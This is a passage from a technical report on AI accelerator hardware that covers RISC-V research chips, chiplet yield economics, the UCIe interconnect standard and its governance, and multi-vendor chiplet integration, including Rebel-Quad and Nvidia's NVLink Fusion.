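A start-up can avoid the problem by selling a card that plugs into a customer's existing x86 or Arm server, because the customer has already paid for the licensed processor. But if a government cut off the supply of such servers, a good RISC-V host would matter much more than RISC-V inside the accelerator.

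### Research chips that compute with RISC-V

Researchers at ETH Zurich have built Occamy, an accelerator without a separate matrix engine. Most of its 432 small RISC-V cores do the arithmetic instead. The cores form 48 clusters, each with eight worker cores and a ninth that moves data (Scheffler, Benz and colleagues, 2025, *Toward Open-Source Chiplets for HPC and AI*). The clusters sit on two chiplets made in a 12-nanometre process, and each chiplet has its own stack of HBM. A larger RISC-V core on each chiplet runs Linux and assigns the work.

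An ordinary small core would be a poor choice for this because it spends many instructions fetching numbers and counting loops, so the ETH team added private extensions. Streaming units feed numbers from memory straight into the arithmetic circuits, and a hardware loop repeats an instruction without fetching it again. The streaming units made matrix multiplication 2.7 times faster and helped keep the arithmetic circuits busy 89% of the time.

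The manufactured Occamy chip multiplied matrices of 64-bit numbers at 0.69 teraflops and 39.8 billion operations per second per watt. With 8-bit numbers, which are more typical of AI, it reached 4.1 teraflops and 263 billion operations per second per watt. It also ran GPT-J, an open language model from 2021, at 490 tokens (word fragments) per second. In that test the chip processed 128 tokens together, which is much easier than generating them one at a time, as a chatbot does.

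Tenstorrent lists 664 teraflops for a Blackhole card in an 8-bit format, about 160 times Occamy's speed. Blackhole draws up to 300 watts, so on paper it is also about eight times as efficient. The comparison is rough because Tenstorrent's figure is a theoretical peak while Occamy's was measured, the two 8-bit formats differ, and the 300 watts cover the whole card. Occamy, which the ETH team built as a demonstration, would not be a competitor even if the figures were adjusted for these differences.

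Occamy works best on irregular problems, such as computing with matrices that are mostly zeros. Scheffler and colleagues found that it kept its arithmetic circuits 5.2 times busier on one such task than leading processors did.

They also plan two successors. Ramora would fit a third more clusters into the same area by replacing Occamy's central switches, which took up 31% of the compute section, with a mesh that links each cluster to its neighbours. The team has laid out the compute section in design software and estimated the rest of the chip. Ogopogo is a concept for four larger chiplets in a 7-nanometre process. The team compares all three with Nvidia's B200, using 64-bit numbers:

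| Chip | Status | Silicon area | Peak speed | Operations per second per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occamy | Built and measured | 146 mm² | 0.88 teraflops | 39.8 billion, measured |
| Ramora | Partly laid out | 143 mm² | 1.29 teraflops | 42.2 billion, estimated |
| Ogopogo | Concept | 448 mm² | 10.3 teraflops | 64.9 billion, estimated |
| Nvidia B200 | Commercial product | 1,600 mm² | 40 teraflops | 82.1 billion, on a different benchmark |

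From these figures, Scheffler and colleagues calculate that Ogopogo would have 19% more computing power per square millimetre than the B200 if both used a 7-nanometre process. They conclude that the remaining gap is largely due to chip size. For AI, that conclusion is too generous to Ogopogo. Scientific simulations need 64-bit numbers, but neural networks mostly use 16 bits or fewer, and the B200's matrix engines are built mainly for those. The calculation also compares a design that nobody has manufactured with a chip whose compute area the team estimated from a published image.

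The closest thing to a European counterpart is EPAC, the European Processor Initiative's RISC-V test chip. It has about 0.3 billion transistors on 27 square millimetres, made in a 22-nanometre process, and it combines three different designs so that researchers can compare them. Mantovani, Banchelli and colleagues (2026), in *EPAC*, describe the three:

- VEC is a processor for scientific computing with very long vectors. One instruction can work on 256 64-bit numbers, which the hardware processes eight at a time over 32 cycles.
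- STX is a group of many small cores for machine learning and for simulations on regular grids.
- VRP calculates with up to 512 bits of precision, for problems in which rounding errors build up.

EPAC is a working chip that has booted Ubuntu Linux and run long scientific benchmarks without trouble. Mantovani and colleagues give a figure of 0.064 teraflops for an STX design, but this is a calculated peak for a typical configuration, not a measurement of the chip. It is about a fourteenth of Occamy's peak at the same precision, so EPAC is better evidence that a group of European institutions can complete a chip than that they can build a fast accelerator.

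VEC uses version 0.7.1 of the vector extension, which was current when the team began work. The team has since had to design a new chip for version 1.0. A company that builds on one of the unfinished matrix extensions today also risks having to design a new chip when the final version differs.

### What an open instruction set saves

RISC-V's direct savings are small. If a start-up would otherwise pay a $1 royalty for the control cores in each accelerator and sells 100,000 accelerators, RISC-V saves it $100,000, plus any upfront fee. That is small compared with the cost of fixing a single mistake after manufacturing. The start-up may also still pay for a finished RISC-V core. Meta licensed the cores in its first MTIA chip from Andes, according to SemiAnalysis, and Blackhole's 16 larger cores come from SiFive.

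Reusing and changing existing cores is worth more. Occamy and EPAC's STX both build on Snitch, a small open core. Occamy runs Linux on CVA6, another open core, and the VRP team modified the same design to handle 512-bit precision. A customer with an ordinary Arm core licence generally could not have made that change. Nvidia uses one family of RISC-V cores, with one set of system software, for more than 30 control tasks, so it does not have to develop a processor for each.

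None of this shortens the later stages of a chip project much. The EPAC team froze its design code in January 2022 and sent the finished files to the foundry that October. The first chips arrived in February 2023, and the team needed until October 2023 to get everything working. The RISC-V effort had a budget of about €30 million across the programme's two phases, from December 2018 to March 2026. An Arm licence would have added to the cost, but most of the work would have been the same.

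It is harder to judge how much software work RISC-V saves, because it saves a lot in one part of the chip and almost none in another. Meta could use the existing open-source compiler Clang for the code that runs on MTIA's RISC-V cores. The standard vector extension also helped, since many of the long-tail operations translate directly into its instructions. But Zhu and colleagues had to write the rest of their compiler from scratch, and the RISC-V standard doesn't help with dividing work among the fixed-function units.

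Triton, an open-source language for writing the short programs, or kernels, that run on accelerators, made Meta's software easier to move to MTIA. Of 16 Triton kernels written for GPUs, 11 ran on MTIA directly and fast enough to be useful. Meta's Triton kernels for matrix multiplication reached more than 80% of the hardware's theoretical limit. Triton would have offered much the same benefit if MTIA's control cores had used Arm instead of RISC-V.

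Knowing RISC-V gives programmers no great advantage on these chips. *Programming RISC-V accelerators via Fortran* (2025) warns that to use Tenstorrent's cards, programmers must learn a new architecture and substantially rewrite their applications.

RISC-V therefore saves the most in the control cores, where compilers, operating systems and debugging tools already exist. Nvidia could afford to design Falcon and maintain its software for a decade. Without RISC-V, a start-up would have to do the same or license a core from a company such as Arm, so the open standard helps start-ups more than Nvidia. A start-up using RISC-V still has to design the matrix engine.

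## How chiplets and the UCIe standard work

A start-up that has to design its own matrix engine might not have to design the parts around it. It could put the engine on one small die and connect that die, inside a package, to others that different companies designed for memory access or networking. These dies are called chiplets, and UCIe specifies the link between them.

Chiplets are older than UCIe. Companies split up their own designs mainly because of size and cost, and they can connect the pieces with private links such as AMD's Infinity Fabric.

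### Why designers split a chip

The machines that print circuits onto silicon can expose only about 858 mm² at a time, which engineers call the reticle limit. A larger product needs more than one die, so Nvidia's B200, with 1,600 mm² of silicon, has two. *Introducing the UCIe 3.0 Specification* (Das Sharma, 2025) lists this limit first among the reasons for the standard. Debendra Das Sharma, an Intel engineer, chairs the UCIe Consortium, so the presentation's performance figures are the consortium's own targets.

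Splitting a chip also lets a company reuse one die in several products and make each die in the process that suits it. A process-specific design block on its own chiplet can stay on its existing process, which avoids the expense of moving it to a new one. For example, the chiplet simulator in *DICE* (Aligholipour, Kaxiras and Yao, 2026) models an AMD server processor with the cores on 5-nanometre dies and the memory controllers on a die made in an older process.

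Smaller dies also waste less silicon. A common estimate of yield, the share of dies that work, is

Y = exp(−D·A)

where D is the average number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of the die. The formula assumes that defects land at random and that a single one ruins a die. Suppose there are 0.1 defects per square centimetre. An 800 mm² die then has 0.8 defects on average, and about 45% of such dies work. A 200 mm² die has 0.2, and about 82% work.

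Four small dies therefore need much less silicon than one large one, before counting the space taken up by the links between them and the packages that fail during assembly. The table assumes that the links make each chiplet 10% larger and that assembly ruins 5% of packages.

| Design | Share that works | Silicon used per good product |
|---|---|---|
| One 800 mm² die | 45% of dies | 1,780 mm² |
| Four 200 mm² chiplets, ignoring links and assembly | 82% of chiplets | 977 mm² |
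| Four 220 mm² chiplets, tested before assembly | 80% of chiplets, then 95% of packages | 1,154 mm² |
| Four 220 mm² chiplets, not tested before assembly | 39% of packages | 2,233 mm² |

The chiplet design uses 35% less silicon than the single die if the chiplets are tested before assembly, and 25% more if they are not. The saving comes entirely from finding a bad chiplet before attaching it to three good ones, because cutting up the silicon does not remove any defects. The chance that four random 200 mm² dies all work is 45%, the same as for one 800 mm² die.

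The formula overstates how many large AI chips are lost to defects, because their makers can switch off damaged parts. Tenstorrent, for example, can still sell a Blackhole die with a few broken tiles. A package that fails after assembly also wastes its HBM stacks, which were scarcer than advanced silicon in 2025. The silicon figures can therefore understate the harm from a 5% assembly loss.

### Testing a die before assembly

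Factories normally test dies on the wafer by pressing fine needles onto their metal contacts. The contacts of the densest chiplet links, called micro-bumps, are too small and close together to probe this way, so Das Sharma recommends testing each die through other bumps. Factories can test the complete link only once both dies are in the package. UCIe therefore includes lane repair, which works around a faulty wire, both at assembly and later in use.

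No test catches every faulty chiplet. If one in a hundred chiplets that pass is faulty, about 4% of packages with four chiplets will fail, and about 11% of those with twelve. A start-up that buys chiplets has to rely on the seller's testing, because a hidden fault may not appear until the start-up has attached its own die and the memory.

Chiplets are also harder to test after assembly. A chiplet in the middle of a package may connect to the outside only through its neighbours, and an engineer cannot attach a measuring instrument to it. UCIe 2.0 therefore defined a common way to reach such chiplets for testing and debugging. JTAG, a long-established test connection, carries up to about 100 megabits per second, so a gigabyte of test data takes about 80 seconds. A basic 16-lane UCIe link at 32 gigabits per second per lane could carry the same data in about 16 milliseconds.

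### Three layers

The standard has three main layers and defines the interfaces between them, so a company can buy the bottom layer from one supplier and the middle layer from another.

The physical layer carries the bits. It includes the PHY (the analogue circuit that sends and receives signals), the bumps and the wires between the dies. UCIe specifies the layout of the bumps, the speeds and the timing, but it does not supply a circuit. A chip designer has to design or buy a PHY, as with a RISC-V core, and needs a new one for each manufacturing process.

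The die-to-die adapter sits above the physical layer and makes the link reliable by detecting errors and having the sender resend damaged data. It also lets several protocols share the wires and determines which optional features both dies will use.

The protocol layer defines what the data means. UCIe carries two established protocols: PCIe, which connects plug-in cards to a computer, and CXL (Compute Express Link), which lets processors and accelerators share memory. Existing software can already find and use devices that follow either one. A streaming mode carries anything else, including the protocols that link the parts of one large processor.

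Streaming appeals to accelerator designers because they can keep an in-house protocol. However, two companies could both follow UCIe, choose different streaming protocols and end up with chiplets that exchange bits correctly but cannot work together.

### One packet crosses the link

Suppose a compute chiplet writes 64 bytes to memory attached to another chiplet, using CXL on an advanced package at the top speed.

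1. When the package starts up, the two dies exchange settings over a slow set of wires called the sideband. They then send test patterns over the main wires, adjust the timing and replace any broken lanes.
2. The protocol layer on the compute chiplet puts the 64 bytes and their address into a flit, a block of fixed size. This example uses a 256-byte flit, which has room for other messages too.
3. The adapter adds a checksum, a short number calculated from the contents, and keeps a copy of the flit.
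4. The physical layer scrambles the bits, so that long runs of zeros or ones do not confuse the receiver, and spreads the flit across 64 lanes. Each lane carries four bytes, or 32 bits, which takes half a nanosecond.
5. The receiving PHY reads the bits in time with a clock signal that arrives on its own wires, and unscrambles them.
6. The receiving adapter recalculates the checksum. If the result matches, it passes the flit up. If not, it asks for the flit again, and the sender uses its copy.
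7. The protocol layer on the second chiplet unpacks the write and hands it to the memory controller.

The retry matters a great deal at this speed. UCIe 3.0 allows one wrong bit in a trillion at its top rate, and 64 lanes carry about four trillion bits a second in each direction, so a link at that limit would have about four errors a second. At the next speed down, the limit is a thousand times stricter, and the same link would have one error every five or six minutes.

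The circuits at the two ends add little delay. Das Sharma (2022), in *UCIe (Universal Chiplet Interconnect Express)*, puts it at less than 2 nanoseconds, excluding the time the memory itself needs.

### How much data a link carries

UCIe has one version for standard packages, UCIe-S, and another for advanced packages, UCIe-A. A standard package connects the dies through the ordinary base they sit on. An advanced package, such as TSMC's CoWoS, places silicon between or beneath the dies, which allows much finer wiring over shorter distances.

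The basic unit of a link is a module. Each lane in a module carries one bit per transfer, and the transfer rate is measured in gigatransfers per second (GT/s). A module's bandwidth in each direction is the number of lanes times the transfer rate, divided by eight to convert bits to bytes. At 64 GT/s, a standard module with 16 lanes carries 16 × 64 ÷ 8 = 128 gigabytes per second (GB/s), and an advanced module with 64 lanes carries 64 × 64 ÷ 8 = 512 GB/s.

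| | Standard (UCIe-S) | Advanced (UCIe-A) |
|---|---|---|
| Lanes per module, each direction | 16 | 64 |
| Distance between bumps | 100–130 micrometres | 25–55 micrometres |
| Maximum length | under 25 mm | under 2 mm |
| Module bandwidth at 32 GT/s | 64 GB/s | 256 GB/s |
| Module bandwidth at 64 GT/s | 128 GB/s | 512 GB/s |
| Bandwidth per mm of die edge at 64 GT/s, both directions | 370 GB/s | 2,634 GB/s |
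| Target energy per bit at 64 GT/s | 0.75 picojoules | 0.5 picojoules |

Bandwidth per millimetre of die edge often matters more than bandwidth per module, because the connections to memory and to every neighbouring die must share the die's limited edge.

HBM4 memory gives a sense of the bandwidth an accelerator needs. Each stack has 2,048 data lines running at up to 8 gigabits per second, for a total of up to 2,048 GB/s. Four advanced-package UCIe modules at 64 GT/s could carry that much in one direction, using about 1.6 mm of die edge and about 8 watts. Standard packaging would need 16 modules, 11 mm of edge and about 12 watts. A start-up could therefore avoid advanced packaging for a link to a network chiplet, for example, but carrying all of its memory traffic this way would take up a lot of die edge.

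Memory makers have also been working on this problem. *JEDEC releases new SPHBM4 standard to slash AI memory costs* (Shilov, 2026) reports on a version of HBM4 that has only 512 data lines and doesn't use the silicon layer underneath. To match HBM4's bandwidth, each line has to run four times as fast.

Aligholipour and colleagues model an on-die connection between cores as 128 bits wide at 2 gigahertz, which gives 32 GB/s. One advanced UCIe module at top speed carries as much data as 16 of these connections. But a die can hold a great many of them, since its wires can be less than a micrometre apart, and they need no PHY. Designers therefore try to keep the heaviest traffic, such as that between a matrix engine and its local memory, on one die.

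Aligholipour and colleagues also show that it is easy to underestimate how much crossing between dies slows a processor. They simulated a 32-core processor, first with links that always take the same time and then with noise, error correction and repeated packets. The chiplet version was practically as fast as a single die with the simple links, but clearly slower in the detailed model. The two models' estimates of processor speed differed by 6.8% on average and by up to 27.6%. The simulated links use a different type of signal and heavier error correction than UCIe, so these percentages do not apply directly to it.

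### From 1.0 to 4.0

The consortium has published five versions since 2022, each of them compatible with the earlier ones.

| Version | Released | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2022 | The three layers, standard and advanced packages, speeds up to 32 GT/s |
| 1.1 | August 2023 | Error handling for more protocols, health monitoring for cars, cheaper packaging options |
| 2.0 | August 2024 | Vertical stacking of chiplets, a common system for testing and management |
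| 3.0 | August 2025 | 48 and 64 GT/s, a standard way to load a chiplet's first software, emergency signals |
| 4.0 | November 2026 | A memory protocol, a low-power option, more security |

Dies stacked face to face can connect across their whole area instead of along an edge. The bumps can be less than 10 micrometres apart, and because the distance between the dies is almost zero, the circuits can be simple and slow. UCIe-3D runs at no more than 4 GT/s and does not use the adapter.

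Much of the rest of the standard deals with problems that arise when several companies' chiplets share a package. For example, the chiplets may tolerate different temperatures, so version 3.0 adds a shared wire that any overheating chiplet can use to make all of them slow down. If that isn't enough, a second wire is used to shut off the power. According to TechPowerUp's *UCIe Consortium Advances from Chiplet Connectivity to System-Level Integration*, version 4.0 adds a way for the system to check that each chiplet is in the state it reports.

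The new memory protocol, UCIe.mem, may matter most for accelerators. The compute die now usually contains the controller for a particular type of memory. Peddie (2026), in *UCIe 4.0 brings memory into chiplets*, explains that UCIe.mem moves the controller to a separate chiplet, which can manage HBM, LPDDR (common in phones) or a later type of memory. An accelerator company could then change its memory without redesigning the compute die.

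The consortium says UCIe.mem has a bandwidth of about 2.5 terabytes per second per millimetre of edge, and that useful data makes up as much as 93.75% of the traffic, or 240 bytes in a 256-byte flit. That bandwidth is almost exactly version 3.0's 2,634 GB/s multiplied by 93.75%, so it looks like the bandwidth of the existing link after overheads, not that of a faster link. It probably counts traffic in both directions, so a chip that mostly reads from memory, as AI chips do when they generate text, might get much less.

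Version 4.0 adds an option that cuts a link's power by 30–80% at 64 GT/s, but according to Peddie both dies should come from similar process generations, share a voltage supply and sit within about 5 mm of each other. These conditions are easy to meet for a company that splits its own processor into matching dies, but harder for a start-up that wants to combine its new compute die with someone else's older one, which is where an open standard should help most.

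Products take years to catch up with the specification. In August 2026, AMD (2026) described chips with UCIe 1.1, a version the consortium had released three years earlier.

### Who runs the consortium

Intel donated the first version of UCIe and founded the consortium in March 2022 with AMD, Arm, Google Cloud, Meta, Microsoft, Qualcomm, Samsung, TSMC and the packaging company ASE. Nvidia and Alibaba completed the board that summer, and the consortium fixed the twelve seats for four years (Trader, 2022, *UCIe Consortium Incorporates, Nvidia and Alibaba Round Out Board*). A start-up would find most of its likely suppliers and strongest competitors on that board.

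New members can join the consortium at two levels, and the fees for both are small for any company that can afford to make an advanced chip. In 2022, adopters paid $2,500 a year to see final specifications and receive the consortium's intellectual property protections. Contributors paid $10,000 a year and could also join the working groups, read drafts and stand for election to the board. Both paid double in the first year.

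More than 150 companies had joined by August 2025. The member list in UCIe Consortium's *UCIe Update* (2025) includes many Chinese firms besides Alibaba:

- ChangXin Memory, which makes memory chips
- the packaging companies JCET and Tongfu
- the chip designers Unisoc, Zhaoxin and Sanechips
- VeriSilicon, which sells design IP, and UniVista, which sells EDA software
- the server maker xFusion and Douyin Vision, part of TikTok's owner ByteDance

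Futurewei, Huawei's American research arm, is also on the list. Huawei itself is not, and neither are SMIC and the AI chip designer Cambricon.

The UCIe consortium is a non-profit incorporated in Delaware, and Delaware law governs its membership agreement. American and Chinese members share drafts in its working groups. Contact of this kind led RISC-V's governing body to move to Switzerland, but the UCIe consortium has stayed under American jurisdiction.

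### Reading the standard and using it

Anyone can request a copy of the UCIe Consortium's *UCIe Specification 1.0* (2022), but the evaluation agreement allows only internal, non-commercial study and does not permit building anything. The consortium can revoke this permission, and the reader may not alter the document or transfer the licence. A company that builds a UCIe link without joining the consortium does so at its own risk and must obtain any patent rights it needs from their owners.

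These terms are much stricter than RISC-V's, which could matter for export controls. Readers are not allowed to share the evaluation copy, so anyone exporting it would have a weaker claim to the US exemption for public technology. Even so, the specification would not necessarily need an export licence.

Membership reduces a company's patent risk, but the company may still have to pay royalties. According to a law firm's article on Mondaq, owners of patents essential to UCIe must license them on "reasonable and non-discriminatory" terms. They cannot simply refuse a start-up a license or charge it far more than others, but they can usually still ask for a royalty. The article also says that chiplets make it less clear who must clear the patents. A company that designs a whole chip is clearly responsible, but if four companies each supply a die for the same package, their contracts have to settle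 who does it.

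## Combining chiplets from different companies

Ideally, a start-up with a better matrix engine would buy its memory and networking chiplets from a catalogue and design only the die that holds the engine. In 2026, it would have struggled to find a seller. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Chiplet Standards Aim For Plug-n-Play*, the chiplets in a package, apart from HBM, all come from one company, which controls how they fit together.

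HBM shows that packages with parts from several companies can work. An accelerator maker can choose among three suppliers because JEDEC, a chip industry standards body, sets the interface. HBM stacks also all do the same job and are made in large volumes. Few other chiplets have these advantages.

### What has to match

UCIe is most complete for the electrical link and the protocols that run over it. Das Sharma (2023), in *SoC Construction Using UCIe*, lists two further layers: the form of the chiplet, including its size and power supply, and the construction of the whole system, including start-up and security. Later versions of UCIe add features in those layers, but many are optional.

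| What must match | What UCIe settles | What the companies must settle |
|---|---|---|
| Bump layout | The pattern of bumps within a link | Die size, and where on the edge the link sits |
| Protocol | How to carry PCIe and CXL, and how two dies agree on options | Any private streaming protocol, and which addresses belong to which chiplet |
| Power and heat | Emergency signals to slow down or shut off | Voltages, current surges, cooling and the total power budget |
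| Start-up and management | An optional way to find, configure and update chiplets | Whether to include it, and the order in which chiplets wake up |
| Security | A way to check a chiplet's state | Whose chiplet is in charge, and who holds the keys |
| Test access | Optional access to chiplets deep in the package | What counts as a working die, and how much the seller reveals about it |
| Liability | Nothing | Who finds the fault and who pays for it |

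Even chiplets that share a protocol can fail to work together. If two chiplets have their control registers at the same address, the processor cannot address one without the other, even though the link delivers every message correctly. Stacked dies have to match even more closely. Das Sharma points out in *UCIe 2.0 Specification* that a die with bumps 1 micrometre apart can bond only with another that has the same spacing.

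UCIe's optional management system makes one chiplet the "management director", which finds and configures the others and coordinates their management. Features specific to one maker may still need that maker's driver, so a start-up that buys a chiplet could depend on the seller's software support for as long as the start-up sells the product containing it.

A test port that lets an engineer look inside a chiplet might let an attacker do the same. According to the UCIe Consortium's *Specifications*, a recent addition to the UCIe standard defines the stages of a chiplet's life, from manufacturing to disposal, and provides a common way to control its test and debugging ports. The MIPI Alliance's *MIPI Debug Over UCIe* describes a companion standard that lets engineers debug several vendors' chiplets at once over a UCIe link.

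These functions also make chiplets more expensive to design. A chiplet needs its own circuits to start it up and protect it, while a block of design IP can rely on the rest of the chip for this. Mick Posner of Cadence told Semiconductor Engineering that these functions turn each chiplet into "a mini-SoC", or a small version of a complete chip.

Contracts between the companies have to set out who pays when a faulty chiplet ruins a package. Suppose a start-up buys a network chiplet for $50 and puts it in a package whose other parts, including HBM, cost $3,000. If one chiplet in a hundred has a hidden fault that ruins the package, the start-up loses an average of $30.50 per package. It recovers only 50 cents of that if the seller refunds just the chiplet's price, but covering the whole loss would take 61% of the seller's revenue from the chiplet. The two companies may also disagree about whether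 the chiplet was already faulty or the packaging firm damaged it.

A trusted certificate would help, and Synopsys lists certification among the standards it wants for a chiplet market. DIGITIMES (2025) reports that one participant at a 2025 industry summit was still asking how to guarantee a "known good die".

### Test chips from two companies

Intel has taken part in two public demonstrations that joined dies from different companies. In 2023 it showed Pike Creek, a test package containing an Intel die made on the Intel 3 process and a Synopsys die made on TSMC's 3-nanometre process. Intel connected them with EMIB, its method of linking dies through a small piece of silicon in the package, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel Flashes World’s First UCIe-Connected Test Chip Package* (2023).

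Each process needs its own PHY, so Pike Creek is good evidence that differently designed circuits from two foundries can communicate. But the companies worked closely together, and Synopsys says their teams simulated each test chip before manufacturing to find problems. A start-up that bought a chiplet from a catalogue could not count on that much help.

In early 2026 Intel and Cadence connected independently designed chiplets in a live demonstration with a test chip called Cameron Creek. UCIe Consortium's *Chiplet Summit 2026* (2026) describes it as the industry's first live interoperability demonstration of UCIe-S, the version for standard packages. The demonstration took place about four years after the first UCIe specification. The link ran at 16 GT/s, a quarter of the top speed in UCIe 3.0. A 16-lane module at that rate carries 32 GB/s in each direction, which is enough for a modest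 network chiplet but only 1/64 of the bandwidth one HBM4 stack can deliver.

Both demonstrations support the claim that UCIe can connect chiplets from different companies. But neither package was a product, so the companies did not have to share a commercial power budget or decide who would compensate a customer if a package failed.

### Rebel-Quad: four dies from one company

Rebellions, a South Korean start-up, has built one of the first AI accelerators to use UCIe's advanced-package version. It demonstrated the accelerator, called Rebel-Quad or Rebel100, live at a chip-design conference in February 2026, according to Digital Today (2026). The accelerator's four compute dies are identical, as Rebellions' *REBEL-Quad* (2025) shows, and Rebellions designed them all.

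Tom's Hardware's *ISSCC 2026* (2026) gives most of the figures below, and Synopsys' *Rebels with a Quad* gives the memory bandwidth.

| Feature | Rebel-Quad |
|---|---|
| Compute silicon | Four dies of 320 mm² each, made by Samsung |
| Memory | Four HBM3E stacks with 144 GB in total and about 4.8 TB/s |
| Package | Samsung's I-CubeS, similar to TSMC's CoWoS |
| Links between dies | UCIe-A at 16 GT/s per lane, 4 TB/s in total |
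| Delay across a link | About 11 nanoseconds |
| Peak speed | 2,000 teraflops with 8-bit numbers, 1,000 with 16-bit numbers |
| Rated power | 600 watts |

On paper, Rebel-Quad roughly matches Nvidia's H200, which draws 700 watts, but it uses considerably more silicon. Its four dies total 1,280 mm², well above the reticle limit for a single die. At the defect rate assumed in the earlier yield example, about 73% of the 320 mm² dies would work.

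Each compute die contains a mesh of small routers that pass data between its cores and memory. Rebellions extends this mesh across the UCIe links, so a core can read from the HBM beside another die much as it reads from the HBM beside its own. Software can therefore treat the package as one processor with 256 routers. It still has to place data carefully, because the memory on the compute dies can supply 128 TB/s, 32 times the total bandwidth of the links. The 11-nanosecond delay is more than five times Das Sharma's figure of under 2 nanoseconds for the circuits at the two ends of a link, though the two figures may not cover exactly the same path.

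Rebellions uses its own protocol for this traffic instead of CXL, so another company's UCIe chiplet could join the mesh only if Rebellions shared the protocol and helped adapt the chiplet.

Power would be harder to coordinate with an outside supplier. When many cores start at once, Rebel-Quad can briefly draw twice its rated 600 watts, and the sudden rise in current makes the voltage dip. Rebellions staggers the cores' start times, limits how quickly they issue instructions, and adds four capacitor-only dies to smooth the supply. It could make these changes because it designed every compute die. A start-up that combined its own die with another company's would need to know how the other die's current rises, and perhaps get the seller to change it.

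Rebel-Quad is strong evidence that a young company can build a large accelerator from small dies joined by a standard link. But the HBM stacks were the only finished chiplets Rebellions bought from other companies, so the chip provides little evidence for an open chiplet market.

### Rival standards and common blueprints

Bunch of Wires (BoW) is an alternative to the physical layer of UCIe. It comes from the Open Compute Project (OCP), a non-profit through which companies share data-centre hardware designs. OCP wanted a low-cost link that would suit many kinds of chip. According to Converge Digest, version 2.0 adds features for memory, including lanes whose direction the designer can configure. Such lanes could suit AI chips, which often read much more from memory than they write to it. A planned variant for simpler packages, BoW Flexi, would run at only about 4 gigabits per second.

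A BoW chiplet cannot connect directly to a UCIe port, so having two standards could divide the market. To reduce that risk, OCP has introduced a link layer that can run over either standard's physical layer (PHY). Designers can then replace the PHY circuits and keep the layers above them.

Arm's Chiplet System Architecture covers the whole system, setting common rules for dividing an Arm-based chip into chiplets. More than 60 companies, including Rebellions, took part in the project, according to Design & Reuse. Arm then gave OCP a version that works with any instruction set, the Foundation Chiplet System Architecture (FCSA). Version 1.0.0 took effect in February 2026, and anyone can download it.

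FCSA describes two ways to build a system. In the "compute-and-hub" design, a hub chiplet provides main memory, cache and connections to the outside, while other chiplets do the computing. In the "compute-tile" design, the compute chiplets provide these functions themselves. The first design is close to what the start-up wants, because it could buy the hub and design only the compute chiplet. FCSA specifies how the parts handle memory, interrupts, security and debugging, which UCIe only partly specifies. But another company still has to make and sell a suitable hub.

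OCP has also worked with JEDEC on a computer-readable description of a chiplet's dimensions, contacts, materials and assembly needs. Design software can use this description to check whether a chiplet fits a package before anyone builds it. White papers from January 2025 describe related kits for materials, assembly and testing.

Tenstorrent launched its own full-system project, the Open Chiplet Atlas, in October 2025 to cover everything from the electrical link to software. A market for compatible chiplets would bring customers to Tenstorrent. The project overlaps with FCSA, and a start-up may have to choose between them if they diverge.

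China has written its own standards for the link between chiplets. A Chinese industry association published one in December 2022, and a national standard, GB/T 46280, followed in 2025 with separate physical layers for ordinary and advanced packages. Chinese members of the UCIe consortium don't need the national standard to build chiplets today, but it would become more valuable to them if American law cut them off from the consortium.

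### Nvidia's bridge into its own system

Nvidia offers a chiplet that other companies can put beside their own accelerators. It belongs to NVLink Fusion, a programme that opens parts of Nvidia's data-centre system to outside processors. NVLink is the proprietary network that lets a rack of Nvidia GPUs share data fast enough to work on one model together. A newcomer's accelerator would join it as follows:

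1. The newcomer gives its accelerator die a UCIe link.
2. It places Nvidia's bridge chiplet in the same package. The bridge translates between UCIe and NVLink, as Nvidia explains.
3. The bridge connects to Nvidia's switches, which can link 72 accelerators at 3.6 TB/s each, according to Nvidia.
4. The accelerators go into racks built to Nvidia's MGX design, with power and cooling from suppliers that already serve Nvidia.

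This saves the newcomer a lot of work. A fast die is of limited use for large models without a network, and a small firm could spend years developing the switches and racks. Even Amazon, which has far more money than any start-up, plans to use NVLink Fusion for its Trainium4 accelerators.

According to Nvidia, the start-up d-Matrix will use NVLink Fusion for its next accelerator, Raptor, and also plans to adopt Nvidia's Vera processors, network cards, data-processing units and Ethernet equipment. d-Matrix would then compete with Nvidia on the accelerator while relying on it for most of the surrounding system. If Nvidia raised its prices or withheld the next bridge chiplet, d-Matrix could keep its compute die but would have to replace much of the rest of the system.

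Nvidia argues that the UCIe link leaves its customers free to choose other options. This is true for the die, because a customer could replace the bridge with one for another network if a company makes one. The main open rival to NVLink is UALink, which companies including AMD and Intel founded in 2024. The analyst firm ABI Research expected the first commercial UALink products at the end of 2026, when NVLink would have been in use for a decade.

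Nvidia also decides who may use its link. ABI Research reported that Nvidia would allow the bridge chiplet only in systems that included an Nvidia GPU or processor. d-Matrix's plans meet that condition, but Amazon's plan to combine Trainium4 with its own Graviton processors does not obviously do so, and Nvidia may have relaxed the condition or made an exception.

In January 2026, SiFive announced that it would build NVLink Fusion into its RISC-V data-centre processor designs so that its customers' chips can connect directly to Nvidia GPUs (SiFive, 2026). Those chips are unlikely to reach the market before 2027, according to Particle's *SiFive Becomes First RISC-V IP Provider to Integrate Nvidia NVLink Fusion*. SiFive's customers could replace an x86 or Arm host processor with an open alternative, but the arrangement also makes Nvidia's GPUs more useful by letting them work closely with one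 more type of host.

Design houses can also draw newcomers to Nvidia's link. Nvidia invested $2 billion in Marvell in March 2026 under agreements that require Marvell to support NVLink Fusion, according to Liang in *NVLink licensing reshapes semiconductor alliance; potential Broadcom truce*. A start-up that hires Marvell as its design house will find the link ready to use. Counterpoint Research says that for Nvidia, the sale of a system based on NVLink Fusion is "the next best thing" to selling one made entirely of its own products.

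### Chiplets for sale

Most chiplets today are used only by the company that designed them. Intel (2026) reports using UCIe in its own new processors. A company that reuses its own die knows the die's weaknesses, can change it for the next product and bears the cost of any failure itself. Such companies have little need for an open market. Electronic Design's *Reflecting on the 2026 Chiplet Summit* (2026) questions whether established chiplet users will benefit from standards such as UCIe, but predicts that they will eventually adopt them.

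An independent seller takes a bigger risk because it must pay to design, manufacture and test a chiplet before it knows how many customers will want that exact combination of size, process and features. A seller of design IP can adapt a circuit for each customer, but a finished die is much harder to change. Buyers also hesitate to build a product around a chiplet with only one supplier.

AMD has announced one of the clearest attempts to sell chiplets for packages that combine parts from different companies. Its Versal RF chiplets combine programmable logic with radio circuits and will have up to four standard and two advanced UCIe interfaces. Customers could add other companies' AI accelerators, processors or radio parts. AMD expects production chiplets in the fourth quarter of 2027 and says it will add UCIe to more such devices "as the market matures". The chiplets suit radar and communications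 better than large AI models, and their maximum of 80 trillion operations per second is too low to replace a data-centre accelerator.

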